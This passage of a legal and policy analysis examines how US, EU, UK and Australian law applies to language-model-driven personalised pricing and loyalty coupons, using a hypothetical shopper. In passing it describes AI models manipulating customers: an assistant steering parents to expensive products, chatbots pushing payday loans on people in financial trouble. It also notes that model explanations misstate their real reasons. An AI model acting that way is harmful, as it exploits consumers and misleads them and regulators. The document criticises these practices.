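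Which of these rules apply does depend on what the language model does. If it estimates how customers will respond to a discount, or chooses the discount, it helps to set a personalised price and the pricing laws can apply. If it only decides which products to show or how to describe them, everyone may face the same price for each product, and the pricing laws largely do not apply. The assistant that steers new parents to expensive thermometers would fall mainly under the general ban on deception. The FTC could act if the assistant passed off a sales pitch as impartial advice, but it would have a harder case if the assistant made only true statements and asked one-sided questions.

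Language models could also make it difficult to give customers the explanation the FTC wants. A system like iFood's is fairly easy to describe, because it uses past orders to estimate the chance of a purchase at each discount. If a language model is given a customer's whole history and told to "win this customer back", its choice may have no single basis that the retailer can identify. The retailer could ask the model to explain the choice, but such explanations do not reliably give the real reasons, as the test with doctors' names showed. The FTC would accept a disclosure only if it was "accurate and complete", and a notice based on the model's explanation could be wrong even if it was clear and prominent.

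## Law and enforcement in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

Since 28 May 2022, online sellers in the European Union have had to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) added this duty to the Consumer Rights Directive. Other EU laws limit profiling, unfair selling, discrimination and some uses of AI, and several can apply to the same coupon.

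Suppose a supermarket app lists a bag of coffee at 6 euros, and a language model chooses each member's coupon from their purchase records. It predicts that Marta, who buys the coffee every week, will buy it anyway. The app gives her 50 cents off and other members 2 euros off, so she pays 5.50 euros and they pay 4. Marta is paying a loyalty penalty, even though nobody has lied to her or used a protected trait.

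### Does the disclosure duty cover coupons?

The duty covers sales made at a distance, so it can protect Marta if she orders the coffee through the app for delivery. It does not apply if she uses the same coupon at the till, even though the same model chose it.

The directive does not define a personalised price. Its preamble describes sellers who use profiling to assess a customer's purchasing power, and excludes dynamic prices that involve no personalisation.

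A case about the dating app Tinder suggests that EU rules on personalised pricing also cover discounts. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that a Swedish consumer group found in 2022 that Tinder charged users different prices without a clear reason. EU consumer authorities then investigated and found that Tinder used automated means to identify people who would not pay the standard rate for premium services, and offered them discounts. In March 2024 the European Commission announced that Tinder had agreed to tell users that these discounts were personalised and why they received them. This was a negotiated commitment, so no court has confirmed the authorities' reading of the law.

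Marta could therefore expect a notice with her coupon. The notice would only have to state that automated decision-making had personalised the price, not that other members got 2 euros off. Because it would appear beside a discount, she might take it as good news. It is less clear whether a member who gets no coupon and pays the full 6 euros is paying a personalised price.

The legal paper *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* (2020) also discusses a right to know the impersonal price. This would help a customer whose price had gone up, but Marta can already see the 6-euro list price and needs to know about the other coupons. Under the preamble, customers are expected to take the risks of a personalised price into account, but Tjon Akon observes in *The Calculus of Data Disclosure and Price Acceptance* that it does not explain how they should assess those risks.

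### Profiling and automated decisions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the supermarket needs a legal basis for profiling Marta. *Retailer loyalty apps* (2026), a review by the law firm Freshfields, found that some retailers ask for consent, others argue that personalisation is necessary to fulfil their contract with the member, and others rely on their legitimate business interests. As of March 2026, there was no case law on these questions for loyalty apps.

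The rules are stricter for health data. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy count as health data. A supermarket would therefore probably need explicit consent to use a model that infers diabetes from a member's shopping, but not to track only how often the member buys coffee.

Marta can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the supermarket must then stop. Objecting would protect her privacy, but it would not get her the better discount. She would presumably lose her personal coupon and pay 6 euros instead of 5.50.

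Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. A company may still make such decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. Rott (2021) judged in a presentation that Article 22 had not yet affected personalised prices, partly because of legal uncertainty.

The Court of Justice has since strengthened it. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the model's prediction about Marta could be an automated decision even if a separate program sent the coupon. In 2025 the court ruled that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually used, and that trade secrets are not automatically grounds for refusing.

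Marta's difficulty is that the effect on her is small. European data protection authorities give the example of prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a product, whereas she pays 1.50 euros more than other members. Paying this every week would cost her 78 euros a year, but the article refers to "a decision", and it is unclear whether a court would consider the combined effect of many small decisions.

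### Unfair selling and the AI Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets shops set their own prices but bans misleading and aggressive selling. The app would mislead Marta if it described her 50 cents as the best discount available. It would probably also break the directive if it left out a required notice about personalised prices. But if the supermarket gives the notice and makes no false claim, a regulator would have to argue that Marta also needed to know about other people's coupons to make an informed choice.

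According to Inside Privacy, the directive also covers profiling that unfairly exploits a customer's vulnerabilities, but it does not define dark patterns, which leaves companies unsure what it prohibits. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a practice is not unfair merely because it may trigger a cognitive bias. Regulators have to establish that it materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation, which an experiment with shoppers could help to show.

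The EU's AI Act has banned two relevant uses of AI since February 2025.

| | Harmful manipulation | Exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a choice the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts behaviour |
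| Harm | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely |

Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, so the supermarket could not defend itself simply by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone. But Marta's coupon would fall outside both, because it changes her price without impairing her judgement, and a difference of 1.50 euros is hardly significant harm. The bans are a much better fit for the chatbots that promoted payday lenders to users with money troubles. A loan at a very high interest rate can do serious financial harm, and the chatbot would be exploiting the customer's economic situation.

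### Discrimination without intent

A different set of EU laws, those against discrimination, would apply if the coupons disadvantaged one ethnic group or sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, explains these laws with an imaginary online bookshop that varies its prices by location to raise profit. People in streets where most residents are Roma turn out to pay 20% more on average.

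The bookshop has not discriminated directly, because it chose its prices for profit, not for reasons related to ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the company cannot justify it. The bookshop's intentions do not matter under this test, whereas a plaintiff under the US Civil Rights Act of 1866 must prove intent.

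In the leading case, a Bulgarian power company placed electricity meters 6 metres above the ground in mainly Roma districts, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. Ms Nikolova, who lived in one of the mainly Roma districts, complained that she could not read her meter. She was not Roma, but the Court of Justice held that the law could still protect her. If a supermarket used a language model to infer members' ethnicity from their shopping and gave worse coupons to those classified as Roma, a member who had been wrongly classified could probably complain too.

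Proving indirect discrimination is difficult because a customer sees only one price. As Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, even a Roma customer who found out that a neighbour paid less would not know whether Roma customers pay more in general. If a customer can present facts that make discrimination likely, the shop has to prove that it did not discriminate. But the customer would usually need statistics to present such facts, and only the shop has the prices. Even the shop may not know its customers' ethnicity, because the GDPR restricts collecting such data.

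The shop can also try to justify the price gap. The shop must have a legitimate aim and use means that are appropriate and necessary, and the harm must not be disproportionate. Zuiderveen Borgesius finds arguments for and against treating higher profit as a legitimate aim. Companies have a fundamental right to conduct business, but the Court of Justice has not explicitly accepted profit as a justification, and it has refused to let governments justify discrimination merely by the need to save money. Judges could also consider the size of the gap, whether the shop has a monopoly and whether the product is a necessity, since a gap would be harder to defend for staple foods than for luxuries.

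EU directives ban discrimination based on race and sex in the sale of goods. They ban discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment, although many member states' own laws go further. None of these laws protects people from discrimination for being regular customers, so Marta would have a claim only if the coupons also disadvantaged a protected group.

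### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each country implements through its own legislation, with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

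According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 of the Act would bar sellers from using profiling to personalise prices in a way "reasonably likely to cause harm" to a customer whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to collect more data to find out whether a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Personalised prices for everyone else would remain legal.

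The rule would protect Marta only if she were vulnerable and the supermarket knew it. Language models complicate this test because they can produce many weak guesses. The CyberAgent system gave a score of 0.45 to the guess that a workbook buyer had started therapy. That is far from reasonable certainty, but a retailer could still use such a score to decide who gets a discount.

The proposal also defines vulnerability narrowly. Besides disability, age and credulity, it covers misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that vulnerability depends on the situation, and that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A tired parent who accepts a poor offer would probably not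 count as vulnerable under the proposed definition.

Other parts of the proposal could affect loyalty apps more. It would ban manipulative interfaces in general and ten dark patterns outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a customer's decision. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for streaks and some other habit-forming features. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models. She compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through settings that companies design.

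BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, supported the plan the day before it was published, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that the Commission also wants the power to enforce consumer law itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover.

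### British supermarkets and British insurers

In November 2024 the CMA, the British consumer regulator, published its review of supermarket loyalty prices. It examined about 50,000 products on loyalty promotions to test the common suspicion that supermarkets inflate the non-member price. It found that 92% offered a genuine saving on the usual price.

If a shop sells coffee at £6 to non-members and £4.50 to members, the CMA's test checks whether £6 is the usual price. It does not show whether prices are personalised, for example whether one member gets a better coupon than another. There appears to be no published CMA finding on how supermarkets choose personal offers.

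Personal offers have become more important since the review. The Grocer reports that Co-op increased its personalised member offers by 67%, to more than 700, and that Marks & Spencer plans to add generative AI to its revamped scheme. Peter Denby, whose company HyperFinity works with the supermarket Asda, told the magazine that much of the money spent on mass promotions goes to customers "who would've bought it full price anyway". He called this the biggest "commercial leak" in British loyalty schemes. To avoid this spending, a supermarket would have to treat customers like Marta much as the app in the example does.

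The UK left the EU before the duty to disclose personalised prices took effect and has not adopted its own version. Since April 2025, however, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of global turnover without going to court, as it previously had to. The CMA opened its first eight cases in November 2025, over practices such as hidden fees and misleading time-limited offers, not personalised loyalty discounts. The act also recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, and these circumstances need not be as serious as under the EU proposal.

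British equality law covers more traits than the EU directives. The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination in selling goods and services by race, sex, disability, religion and sexual orientation, and by age for adults, with exceptions such as discounts for pensioners. However, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant decisions by software alone in more situations than before, provided that people can contest them and ask for human intervention. The limits remain tighter for sensitive data.

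Since January 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has banned home and motor insurers from quoting an existing customer a higher renewal price than an equivalent new customer would get. Insurers used to attract people with cheap first-year policies and then charge a loyalty penalty by raising the price for those who stayed. The FCA expected the ban to end some of the cheapest deals for new customers, because renewing customers had been paying for them.

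### Australia's loyalty inquiries

In a December 2019 report on loyalty schemes, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) criticised vague privacy policies and broad consent terms that gave members little idea of how companies used their data. It also asked companies to stop automatically linking members' payment cards to their profiles, which let companies track purchases even when members did not scan their loyalty cards.

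The ACCC recommended a ban on unfair contract terms, stronger privacy law and a general ban on unfair trading practices. Companies have faced penalties for unfair terms in standard consumer contracts since November 2023. In October 2024, the federal government committed to the ban on unfair trading practices. The ACCC examined loyalty schemes again in its supermarket inquiry and called for more transparency in its March 2025 report.

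From 10 December 2026, a new Australian privacy rule will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal data they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. As with the EU's rule on automated decisions, one smaller coupon is unlikely to count as a significant effect. A privacy policy also describes a company's practices in general, so Marta could not use it to find out why she got 50 cents off.

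### Would a notice help Marta?

The most direct evidence on price notices comes from a laboratory experiment that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2021. The OECD and an Irish research institute tested online notices about personalised pricing on participants in Ireland and Chile. The notices did little to help participants recognise or understand personalised prices, and had no significant effect on what they bought.

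Similarly, the bookshop and investment chatbot experiments did not find that disclosure significantly changed what people chose, though those notices were about steering rather than prices.

A more specific notice might work better. If Marta learned that members had received between 50 cents and 2 euros off the same coffee that week, she could try another shop, complain, or buy less often so that the model no longer predicted she would buy anyway. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice in a loyalty programme. Having to publish the range of its discounts might also lead a supermarket to narrow it.

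### Consent, bans and audits

Consent gives Marta a choice only if she can refuse and still get a reasonable offer. Rott considers it very weak protection because "we always consent". German consumer groups have also challenged how retailers obtain consent. In March 2026 a court in Bamberg ruled that the discount chain Netto could reserve discounts for app users, which means shoppers who avoid the app to protect their privacy pay more. The EU's Court of Justice is considering whether handing over personal data counts as a "cost", according to Freshfields. If it does, retailers may have to stop advertising loyalty apps as free.

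WIK, a German research institute that contributed to the Commission's review of consumer law, recommends a clear option for a non-personalised service. Suppose the supermarket gives half of its members 50 cents off coffee, the other half 2 euros off, and anyone who refuses profiling the average, 1.25 euros. Marta and everyone else with a small coupon would do better to refuse. The standard discount would then go mainly to people who would have bought the coffee anyway, so the supermarket would have a reason to cut it. The option would help Marta for long only if a rule kept the standard discount at a reasonable level.

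A ban on unequal coupons would be easier to enforce than a duty to explain them. Two members could compare phones, and different discounts on the same coffee would be evidence of a breach. But, as with the American bans, the supermarket might respond by giving everyone the smaller discount. A narrower ban, like the FCA's, would only forbid giving existing customers worse terms than equivalent new customers. The supermarket could still personalise coupons in other ways, and an "equivalent new customer" would be harder to define for a weekly shop than for a yearly insurance policy.

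An audit could find patterns that no individual member can see. With the supermarket's full coupon records, a regulator could compare average discounts for frequent and occasional buyers and, where it had reliable data, for men and women or different ethnic groups. Competitors cannot make these comparisons because, as The Grocer notes, personalised offers let supermarkets discount out of their rivals' sight. The AI Act does not require such an audit. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not retail discounts.

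Auditors also need a rule to check against. If an audit found that the app gave its most frequent buyers the smallest coupons, the supermarket could reply that no European law forbids this. The FCA could act on a similar finding in motor insurance, where it has banned the loyalty penalty and requires insurers to report pricing data and confirm that they comply.
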